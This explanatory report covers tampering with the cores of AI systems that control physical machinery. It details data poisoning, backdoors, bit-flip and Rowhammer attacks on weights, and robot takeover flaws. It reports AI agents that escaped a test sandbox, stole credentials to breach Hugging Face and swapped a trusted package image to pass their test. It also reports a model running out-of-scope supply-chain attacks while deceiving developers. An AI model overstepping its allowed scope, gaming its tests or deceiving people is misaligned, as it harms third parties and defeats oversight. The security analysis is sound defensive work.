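# Tampering with the core of an AI system and its consequences for human safety in automated operations

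## What an AI system's core consists of, and what tampering with it means

Companies now use artificial intelligence to run or help operate machinery that can injure people, such as robots in warehouses, vehicles on public roads, and pumps and valves in industrial plants. The behaviour of these machines depends on files, programs and devices that a person with the right access can change. These parts make up the core of the AI system, and tampering means an unauthorised change to any of them. Tampering can cause harm by making a robot arm swing too fast, preventing a vehicle from braking or leaving a valve open.

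In a hypothetical warehouse, sixty mobile robot arms fetch boxes from shelves and carry them to packing tables. Each has a wheeled base, a jointed arm and several cameras, and all sixty run copies of the same AI model, which turns camera images and a written order into movements. People walk the aisles to restock shelves and repair machines, so every robot also carries a safety controller, a separate device with no AI in it. If the robot crosses a limit, such as a speed limit, the controller brings it to a safe state, the condition in which it is least likely to hurt anyone. Nobody drives the robots, but one supervisor in another city watches all sixty on screens.

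### The parts of the core

Most of a model's abilities are stored in its weights, the learned numbers that a neural network uses to turn inputs into outputs. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where developers write explicit instructions, whereas a model acquires its behaviour from patterns in training data. This makes a model harder to look after, because a programmer can read an altered line of code and see what it does, but an altered weight is one number among millions or billions and has no meaning by itself. In the warehouse, the weights store the robots' ability to tell a box from a hand and to plan a path for the arm around either.

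Standing instructions, which developers call the system prompt, are text that the system's operator supplies to the model along with every request, such as "Move at walking pace when a person is in the aisle." At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. According to the company's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that, according to the company, the change had circumvented its review process for prompts. On xAI's account, whoever made the change altered Grok's behavior with new text alone, without touching the weights.

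Instructions of this kind influence a model's behavior but do not guarantee it. After a later episode in July 2025, Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). The walking-pace instruction makes slow movement more likely but does not limit the motors.

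Memory is whatever the system keeps from one task to the next and feeds back to the model, such as a map of the aisles, a note that shelf 14 is blocked, or a record of earlier orders. A false entry can misdirect robots for as long as it stays there, even if the weights and instructions are unchanged.

Filters are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. A filter in the warehouse might reject any order that sends a robot into a closed aisle. Unlike the safety controller, which is outside the core and monitors the machine itself, a filter belongs to the AI system and examines orders and plans. It often runs on the same computer as the model, so an intruder who reaches one may reach both.

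The core also includes the software and hardware that run the model. A program running on processors loads the weights, performs the calculation and passes the result to the motors. If somebody alters the program that converts the model's output into joint angles, the arm goes to the wrong place even though the model's output was correct. *Model Manipulation*, a short guide from the US research organisation RAND, names the weights, the architecture (how the weights connect), the configuration and the execution environment as places where an attacker can embed malicious functions.

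In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries and the European Union published their own voluntary inventory of these parts, a "software bill of materials" for AI systems. SecurityWeek lists its seven groups of entries, which include models, datasets, infrastructure and security properties. The infrastructure group includes specialised AI hardware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance to Tackle AI Supply Chain Risks*.

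The last part is the update channel, the route by which new weights, instructions and software reach the machines. It is easy to forget because it doesn't affect how they behave today. In the warehouse, a server sends each new version to all sixty robots overnight, so whoever controls that server controls how the robots will behave tomorrow. Banerjee and Aarne worry in particular about model swaps, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the legitimate one. Swapping one file on the server would change all the robots, whereas an adversary would have to bribe or deceive sixty human drivers one by one.

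### Why no single part holds a model's "ethics"

An AI system's good behaviour has several sources, and no part of its core is an ethics module that an intruder could switch off. Developers train a model to refuse some requests, which puts the refusals in the weights, and then filter its inputs and outputs after release, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes. The operator's instructions also influence what the system does. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, calls the strategy defence-in-depth, which aims to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails. A warehouse robot may refuse to push a pallet towards a person because of its training, its filters, the operator's instructions, or a combination of these.

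Even within the weights, good conduct is linked to the rest of the model's behavior. The evidence comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a well-behaved language model that, after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, they presented the same code as material for a security course, and most of the broad effect disappeared. The change therefore depended largely on the purpose the code appeared to serve.

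Another result in the same paper seems to point the other way. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly released model, the researchers found a pattern of internal signals that was present before any fine-tuning and common to four unrelated subject areas. Removing the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding it to the original model increased misalignment with the dose, up to 45.4%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines attention heads, the small units that move information between positions in a text, and reports that three of the five most influential locations recurred in every fine-tuned model. So parts of a model's behaviour can be located inside it. But these researchers located a tendency that affects behaviour in many subjects at once, which is quite different from a store of moral rules that one could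 lock or delete.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. They reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data, and the quick repairs that others had reported largely vanished once they controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) separates eight kinds of bad behaviour and warns that any reported rate depends on the model, the dataset and the training set-up. All of this work concerns language models that answer questions, not robots. It does support the modest claim that an engineer who finds that an intruder altered one narrow skill has no grounds to assume that everything else is unchanged.

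### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Information security protects three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see something, availability means that it works when people need it, and integrity means that it is free from unauthorised changes. Banerjee and Aarne give an example of a threat to each in AI. Stealing model weights threatens confidentiality, overwhelming a data centre with traffic threatens availability, and inserting a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen signal appears, threatens integrity.

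The three kinds of attack affect people in the warehouse aisles differently. If a thief copies the weights, the robots move exactly as they did the day before. If an attacker blocks the servers, the robots lose their orders and, in a sound design, stop. After an integrity attack, the robots keep running with something wrong in them. Banerjee and Aarne consider integrity the neglected property of the three, since outages cost companies money directly and the theft of weights has already attracted a good deal of work. They offer no measurement to support this judgement of the field, though the commercial reasoning is plausible.

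They divide integrity attacks into two kinds. Model sabotage makes a model perform worse. An attacker might add random noise to the weights, causing the warehouse arms to misjudge distances and drop boxes. Model subversion makes a model act for the attacker while it still appears to work. Their example is an autonomous drone that functions normally until a specific visual marker comes into view and then fails to engage its target. The most extreme form of subversion they describe is "secret loyalties", in which a model would pursue an attacker's interests across many situations without any signal. They think current models lack the capability for this but future ones may acquire it.

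Banerjee and Aarne rank sabotage as the lesser worry because ordinary performance monitoring and benchmark tests reveal it fairly easily, and they doubt that anyone would invest much in it at present. But they are writing about the most advanced general-purpose models and their use in government, and their ranking applies poorly to heavy machinery. Somebody can discard the bad code that a clumsy coding assistant produces, but when an arm that lifts 30 kilograms becomes clumsy, the first sign of trouble may be an injury. Even a small loss of performance could cause one. If the model fails to recognise a crouching person slightly more often than before, the average score for a day's work in the warehouse will barely change.

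### Tampering and misleading inputs

An attacker can also cause a wrong movement while leaving the core exactly as its developer released it, by finding an input that the model handles badly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this evasion in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The taxonomy includes well-known cases in which altered images caused vision systems to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, or an autonomous vehicle to swerve into the oncoming lane.

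Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they control. An attacker who controls the training data, the model's parameters or the source code can tamper with the system by changing the model itself, while one who can only query a finished model or control its input data cannot. They still classify evasion as an "integrity violation" because the output ends up serving the attacker, so they use "integrity" more broadly than Banerjee and Aarne do.

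Attacks on a model's inputs and attacks on its weights require different remedies. Suppose someone sticks a printed pattern on a warehouse shelf and one robot after another mistakes the shelf for open floor. A worker can end the attack by peeling off the pattern, though the model remains vulnerable to other patterns. If someone has altered the shared weights instead, every copy of the model has the fault until someone replaces the file.

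Some attacks involve both tampering with the core and manipulating its inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first tampers with the model and later shows it the signal that activates the backdoor. A misleading message that a robot reads once and discards is only an input, but if the system stores the message in memory and feeds it back with each later order, the attacker has also changed part of the core.

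### Safety, security and the levels of a plant

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, including those used for industrial control, building management and fire control. "Safety" means something different in OT than in the AI field, where it can cover anything from polite answers to the survival of humanity. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies from seven countries, uses the word only for functional safety, the part of physical safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. It defines security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems.

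A machine can have either security or safety without the other. A robot with excellent passwords and a badly designed brake is secure but unsafe. If the brake is sound but everyone knows the password, the robot may run for years without hurting anyone until somebody misuses the password. Tampering turns a security failure into a safety failure. The agencies explicitly list the risk that people can manipulate AI data, models and deployment software to produce wrong outcomes or bypass functional safety measures.

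CISA and its partners use the Purdue Model to show where AI fits in a plant. This widely accepted model arranges industrial equipment in levels, from the devices that interact directly with the physical process up to the office network. The following table condenses their table of AI uses, which includes both established and potential ones.

| Level | What operates there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
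| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Supply data for training models or for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Controllers that regulate one process, cell or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Control systems and operator screens for one process or line | Models that look for early signs of equipment faults and alert operators |
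| 3: site-wide supervisory | Systems that manage and record production across the site | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide IT | Language models and AI agents for workflow; analysis of plant data; threat detection |

Levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive models, while levels 4 and 5 typically use large language models, often on data exported from the plant. In every example at levels 2 and 3, the model produces an alert or a recommendation and a person decides what to do. The invented warehouse is unusual compared with the examples in this table because its model interprets written orders, as an office system might, but also moves machinery at the bottom levels with no person in between. The agencies urge caution with such active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and write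 that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. Under that advice, the safety controller should make the decision to stop for a person in the aisle.

The levels show where an AI system runs, which can differ from what it can reach. *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises a 2026 survey of industrial operators by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. About 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among the deployments in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents did not know whether another 26% could. These figures are self-reported, so the true share could be well above a quarter. SANS found that respondents did not know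 partly because the AI platform, the cloud host and the automation vendor each supply a piece, and no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. If a model on an office network can write to control systems, tampering with it could push a temperature or pressure target beyond what the equipment can safely handle.

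## How intruders and insiders gain access to the core

Some ways of changing part of an AI system's core require only an internet connection, while others require working at the company or being within radio range of the robot. An attacker who makes a change from further away usually has less control over its effects.

### Public training data

Developers train large models on text, images and code from the public internet, so anyone who can publish there can try to influence what a model learns. Researchers call this data poisoning. The attacker needs no access to the developer's computers, but the weights change only if the developer trains on the planted material. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator", working alone, placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1, a language model developed in China, learned from that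 text, and users could then get around its safety guardrails. In an experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, Anthropic researchers used only 250 planted documents to create a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights.

The attacker cannot tell whether the developer's filters will discard the planted material, or whether it will have the intended effect if it gets through. Banerjee and Aarne compare the method to "spray and pray".

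After the main training, developers shape a model's behavior with smaller, mostly private collections of examples. Poisoning these usually takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne note one exception. If a developer keeps training a model on its users' ratings, outsiders could coax bad answers out of the model and then give them a thumbs-up.

### Third-party models and add-ons

A company that does not train its own model can download one, or an add-on such as a ready-made filter, from a site such as Hugging Face, where people share models and datasets. An attacker can upload an altered version and wait for somebody to choose it. This gives the attacker far more control than planting training data does, because they can train and test the altered model privately before uploading it. RAND rates the direct manipulation of a model as moderately difficult, but adds that such attacks have become easier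 with the growth of open model repositories, where users often cannot verify a model's history.

Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* describes a repository that posed as an OpenAI project called "Privacy Filter". It appeared among Hugging Face's trending uploads and carried malware that stole downloaders' passwords and keys. The attack targeted these credentials rather than a model's behaviour, but people chose the repository because they trusted the name and the site, and they could have downloaded altered weights for the same reason.

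### Software packages and updates

Developers often bundle a model with the software that runs it in a package called a container image, and store these images in an online repository called a registry. Machines fetch new versions from there. Anyone who can write to the registry can replace an image and so change both the model's weights and the software that runs it.

In *Silent Sabotage*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser scanned the internet for registries that should have been private but required no password. They found 8,817, and roughly 70% of these (6,259) appeared to accept uploads as well as downloads. They inferred this from the servers' responses without uploading anything. An independent researcher they cite did test uploads, and placed harmless images in 3,719 of 4,569 open registries.

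The images held 1,453 different AI models. Some came from companies that sell traffic-inspection and face-recognition systems to cities. Almost half the models used ONNX, a standard format for moving models between programs, which has no built-in check that a file is still the one its developer released. In their own mock-up, Oliveira and Fiser downloaded an image, altered the model inside it and put the image back. They report that the weaknesses at the city-surveillance companies were found before any attacker used them, so their study measures how many openings for attack existed and does not record a real attack.

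The warehouse's update server has the same function as such a registry, and the robots would install an altered image from it as an ordinary update.

### Stolen credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that a computer uses to verify a user's identity. An intruder who has one can change whatever its owner can change, and the system will usually record those changes under the owner's name.

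Intruders relied heavily on exposed credentials to breach Hugging Face in July 2026. They were AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a command line. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that the agents broke out of their isolated test environment and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test. On 10 July, one agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had permission to write to the platform, then posted the credentials where other agents could read them. The agents combined such credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of the worker systems that process its datasets and to copy four private code repositories.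 They also gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines.

Because so many developers download models from Hugging Face, it matters whether the agents altered any. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or hosted applications, and that it had checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. OpenAI's later account of the intrusion also describes no change to a hosted model. The agents did modify one of Hugging Face's private code repositories on 13 July and proposed the change for inclusion, but it never reached a release or a live system.

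According to both companies, the public models remained intact. But Hugging Face gave its assurance only three days after the intrusion ended, while it was still assessing the damage, and the assurance does not cover private models. It is also less reliable for datasets than for models, since OpenAI describes agents writing to public datasets to relay commands and store copied data.

The agents were looking for test answers, and that aim probably protected the models more than any barrier did. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An intruder with the same 14 credentials who wanted to plant an altered model could have started with the files in those users' own accounts.

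### Insiders

Employees and contractors can log in with their own passwords rather than stolen ones. According to Banerjee and Aarne, insiders at an AI company can access the private data used in the later stages of training, study the filters that screen it, and design poisoned examples that will pass. Junior engineers handle data and weights directly without attracting much attention. Executives can often override security controls, and can explain unusual access as a business need.

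Criminal law may deter some intruders and insiders, though its reach is uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne write that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, they expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To their knowledge, no court has tested that law against an employee who subverts a model using access the employer granted.

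RAND's guide covers insiders who work where a model runs as well as where developers build it. In the warehouse, these might be a technician who installs updates or a contractor who set up the robots and still has an account. They would not need to understand neural networks. According to xAI, someone altered the Grok chatbot's answers in May 2025 just by changing text and getting around the review process. Somebody with similar access in the warehouse could delete the instruction to have the robots move at walking pace near people.

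### Access to the device itself

An attacker who reaches the robot's own computer can change everything stored on it, including its memory, which attacks from further away may never reach. This does not always require opening the casing. In 2025 security researchers published a flaw called UniPwn in robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, including the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. The flaw was in the wireless function that owners use to connect a new robot to their network, and it gave anyone within Bluetooth range complete control of the robot's computer. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that every unit relied on the same built-in keys, so a method that worked on one robot would work on the others. They also called the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that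 other commercial robots may be even less secure.

Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the flaw could also let an infected robot look for other Unitree robots nearby and take them over without human help, ZME Science reports. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this more cautiously as something that "could potentially" happen. If the warehouse's robots had such a flaw, an attacker might need to reach only one of them, since the robots pass each other in the aisles all day.

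Makris added that an attacker could hide a program in the robot's start-up routine and secretly block new firmware (the software built into the machine), so the owner would believe that a repair had worked when it had not. In another experiment, the researchers ran an AI agent on a G1, and the agent began preparing an attack on other systems. They name the manufacturer's cloud control system as a possible target. A successful attack on that system would let someone with access to one robot reach many others, including robots far out of radio range.

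Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, said Unitree had ignored the researchers' private warnings. According to the survey, an earlier Unitree model, the Go1, had a security problem several years before UniPwn, and later improvements did not carry over consistently between generations. The survey contrasts Unitree's record with that of Boston Dynamics' Spot, which people in the field widely treat as a security benchmark. When the researchers published the flaw, police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2 as a robotic police dog, according to ZME Science.

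The table below sets out what each route requires and what it reaches.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Part of the core it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | The ability to publish where developers collect data | Weights, but only if the developer trains on the planted material |
| Third-party models and add-ons | An account on a sharing site, and a victim who downloads the file | Weights, filters, or the software that runs them |
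| Software packages and updates | Permission to write to a package store, registry or update server | Running software, and any weights or instructions packed with it |
| Stolen credentials | A working password, key or token | Whatever the credential's owner can change |
| Insiders | A job or contract that brings legitimate access | Private training data, weights, instructions or filters, depending on the job |
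| The device itself | Physical contact or short-range radio | Everything stored on that machine, including its memory |

### Which attackers and routes matter most

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker and judge how likely each is to attempt an integrity attack on a leading AI laboratory. They consider states the most likely. States have large budgets and know of unpublished software flaws, and some have already attacked industrial control systems, although exposure would damage their diplomatic relations and might provoke retaliation. They rate insiders as moderately likely to try, because insiders' access makes success more feasible even though they risk prison. Terrorist organisations are also moderately likely to try, but less likely to succeed, since their limited skills restrict them to crude methods such as poisoning public data. The fourth kind is a misaligned AI agent,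 a system that has acquired goals its developers did not intend. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models probably cannot carry out such an attack but that future ones may be able to.

They leave criminals off the list, arguing that altering a model takes more skill and brings in less money than stealing its weights or locking up a company's files for ransom.

Banerjee and Aarne rank data poisoning above direct changes to the weights, chiefly because direct changes are easier to notice. A laboratory saves copies of a model throughout training and records how many errors each copy makes. If someone adds random noise to the weights, the model makes far more errors than the saved copies, and if someone sets weights to zero, the zeros are visible in the file. Poisoned data produces neither sign, because the model learns the bad behaviour in the same way as everything else. Banerjee and Aarne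 cite *Phantom Transfer*, a study in which a model that screened training data failed to remove the poisoned examples even after the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

This reasoning is sound for crude damage but weaker for a careful edit that changes one behaviour without changing the overall error rate. Oliveira and Fiser warn that small changes to weights may go unnoticed without rigorous testing. Banerjee and Aarne themselves make an exception for model swaps, and recommend that developers sign each saved copy of a model so that a substitute will not match the signature.

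For a warehouse robot, the ranking of attack routes is mostly reversed. The warehouse operator receives a finished model and would normally have no saved copies from training, or records of their errors, to compare it with, so it lacks the evidence that makes direct changes easy to spot in a laboratory. Poisoning public data is also a poor way to attack a particular site. The planted material would have to survive the robot maker's choice of base model, its data filters and its further training on robot movements, and even then the attacker could not be sure that this warehouse would buy the result. Someone who wants to affect these sixty robots would do better to target the update server, a technician's password or the robots themselves.

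The likely attackers change too. A dismissed technician whose account still works can attack without the backing of an intelligence service. Criminals are also likely attackers, since they could demand a ransom by halting sixty robots or threatening to make them dangerous. These sources contain no measurements of how often such people attack robot fleets, so this is an inference from motive and opportunity. States remain the greater worry for plants that supply power or water, where disruption serves a political purpose.

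Banerjee and Aarne's ranking applies better one step up the supply chain. A manufacturer that trains one model for thousands of robots is in much the same position as a laboratory, because its training data is worth poisoning and a state might consider the effort worthwhile.

### AI agents as intruders

The events of July 2026 have already made part of this ranking out of date. While the agents in OpenAI's test were looking for a way into Hugging Face, one of them also tampered with software inside OpenAI. It caused OpenAI's package store to save an image that the agent controlled under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the trusted image could then have received and run the agent's version. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did so. The agent was trying to take over the computer that its test required it to break into, and the substitution would have let it pass.

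This was an integrity attack through the update route. An agent carried it out by pursuing an ordinary assignment too persistently, without needing a lasting hostile goal. Banerjee and Aarne's category of misaligned agents does not quite cover this case because it centres on systems that scheme to protect their own aims.

The attack also differed from a human intrusion in the number of agents involved. METR, an AI research institute that reviewed the incident, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had a chance to intervene early, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff on 27 June to suspicious activity from the same kind of test. They traced it to agents misusing the package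 store, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July, a week after the breach ended.

Similar behaviour appeared that month in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, which ran seven models through two simulated networks, 122 times in total. Its technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to help with its attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

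AISI then deliberately studied supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder corrupts software that the victim will later install from a trusted source. On 28 September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra conducted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. The targets were outside the scope of the task. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

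The test conditions limit how far these figures apply elsewhere. AISI tested Astra before its release and switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. The model had no real internet access and received a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. Astra often asked for permission, got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as consent. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. Because the 29.2% rate comes from a simulation without these classifiers, it does not predict how often the released product would attack anyone, though AISI thinks it possible that the model could attempt the same outside a simulation.

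In December 2026 AISI published results from a test of AI agents' skill at attacking a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The agents began with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to take control of its research section. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a break-in of this kind would no longer need a state's budget.

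The network was easier to attack than a real one in some respects. No security staff were watching it, AISI had turned off some of the Windows protections, and a misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones. The agents in these tests attacked office-style networks and software projects, not robots or industrial controllers. But a robot maker stores its model weights and builds its updates on such networks, so an agent could tamper with the robots without connecting to them.

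## Direct changes to weights, instructions and running software

An intruder who has reached the core can change anything from a single bit in a model's weights to the whole program that runs the model. The size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect, since one altered bit can make a model useless, while slight changes to millions of weights may leave its behavior almost the same.

### A single flipped bit

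A computer stores each weight as a row of bits. In a common 16-bit format, the first bit gives the sign, the next five give an exponent that sets the number's scale, and the last ten give a fraction that sets the value within that scale. The value is 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction), with a minus sign if the first bit is 1.

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) uses a weight of 0.5 as an example. Its exponent bits are 01110, which is binary for 14, and its fraction is zero, so the value is 2^(14 − 15), or 0.5. If the first exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. Other flips change the weight much less. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the last fraction bit gives 0.500488.

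The error spreads through the calculation y = Wx, in which a layer multiplies a list of inputs x by a table of weights W. Each output is a sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. If a layer has inputs 0.2 and 0.4, and the weights for its first output are 0.5 and 0.25, that output is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2. After the flip changes the 0.5 to 32,768, the output is 32,768 × 0.2 + 0.1, or about 6,554. The layer's other outputs stay the same because they use other weights. But the next layer includes the wrong output in all of its sums, where it is far larger than the other terms, so the camera image soon has hardly any effect on the result.

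The damage also depends on the input. If the first input is 0, its product with the enormous weight is still 0, so the change to the weight stays hidden. If the first input is 2, the product exceeds the largest number the format can hold, and the program may stop with an error. Guo and colleagues count such errors as a failure of stealth.

Developers often store weights as 8-bit integers to save memory, a practice called quantisation. This limits the damage from a flipped bit, because the software divides each layer's range of weights into equal steps and one flip can move a weight by at most 128 of them. That distance is about the size of the layer's largest weight. In a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, a flip could turn 0.5 into roughly −0.5 but never into 32,768.

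An attacker can wreck a quantised model by flipping a few well-chosen bits. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, an early example, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) searched the weights of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, for the most damaging bits. Flipping 13 of the 93 million bits reduced the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories of photograph, from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. Flipping 100 bits at random reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The search required a copy of the weights and a few hundred sample images.

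Random damage can be more serious at higher rates. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, with about three in every 10,000 weight bits flipped. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 caused severe failure. In some of those 26, the researchers found single bits that could cause the failure alone. The rate of flipped bits was nearly 300 times that in the random test on ResNet-18, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

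### Flipping bits without permission to write

Flipping single bits in the weights is useful to an attacker who cannot write to them directly, because an effect called Rowhammer lets a program change memory it has no permission to change. Memory chips hold each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in closely packed rows. When a program reads one row very rapidly, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and flip bits there.

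Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to cause Rowhammer flips in the memory of a separate GPU, an NVIDIA A6000. They found eight bits they could flip and tried four of them against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the four landed on the top exponent bit of a weight, and in the worst case ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.02%. The other two landed in the fraction, and average accuracy across the five models barely changed from 71.26%.

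These are the most damaging results from 50 attempts on each model, which took about 30 minutes. The attacker was an ordinary user whose programs took turns with the victim's on the same GPU, an arrangement some cloud services allow. The GPU's error correction was off. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

Error correction stores extra bits that allow the memory to repair a single flipped bit. NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence, but it proved weaker than expected. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, increased the number of flips on the A6000 from 16 per gigabyte to more than 114,000. With so many, two or three sometimes fall in the same protected block. Error correction can detect two flips but not repair them, and it may "repair" three incorrectly. With error correction on, the attack crashed the A6000 about once an hour,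 and the researchers also showed that an ordinary user could gain full control of the machine.

They demonstrated this takeover without altering a model, but someone with full control of a machine can replace the weights. NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a computing network for researchers, summarises the guidance as covering systems-on-chip as well as GPUs. Many robots carry a system-on-chip, which combines several processors in one part, but all four GPUs in the GPUThor experiments were workstation models.

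### One flip that leaves the model working

Operators soon notice a classifier that gets everything wrong. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) instead used a single bit flip to plant a backdoor in image classifiers with 32-bit weights. They chose flips that changed a weight moderately, such as from 0.75 to 1.5, and then computed a faint image pattern that greatly increased the input to that weight.

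One of the models recognised German traffic signs with 90.85% accuracy. The flip reduced this by only 0.16 percentage points, yet the model assigned images carrying the pattern to the attacker's chosen category 99.35% of the time. The pattern alone succeeded in 4.57% of cases, and the flip alone in 3.27%. Across four models, the average attack success rate was 99.6% and the average loss of accuracy was 0.06%.

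*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a way to plant a backdoor in a quantised model by flipping a single bit. The attacker has a full copy of the weights, about 1,000 ordinary images and a program running on the same computer as the model. Li and colleagues flipped real bits on two desktop computers with older types of memory.

*ROBBIN* (2026) raises a practical objection to this line of work. Only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable to Rowhammer, their locations differ on every device, and trying to flip one may flip others. A stray flip in an exponent or sign bit could ruin the model that the attacker wants to keep working. Li and colleagues found 1,618 suitable weights in the last layer of the traffic-sign model, which partly answers the objection because an attacker can pick a weight that matches a vulnerable cell. But a wide choice of weights does not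 prevent stray flips, so the near-perfect success rates describe what happens after a clean flip and are weaker evidence of how often an attacker would get one.

### Language models and robot models

Language models have far more weights than these classifiers, and researchers had expected this redundancy to protect them. Guo and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and found that a single bit flip could disable any of them when the weights were in a 16-bit format. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 68% to 0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They considered only flips that kept the weight within its layer's normal range, so a scan for extreme values would not find the change. Quantised weights gave some protection. When they confined the attack to 8-bit weights, a single flip succeeded in 11 of 14 tests, and Gemma 3 12B needed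 several flips.

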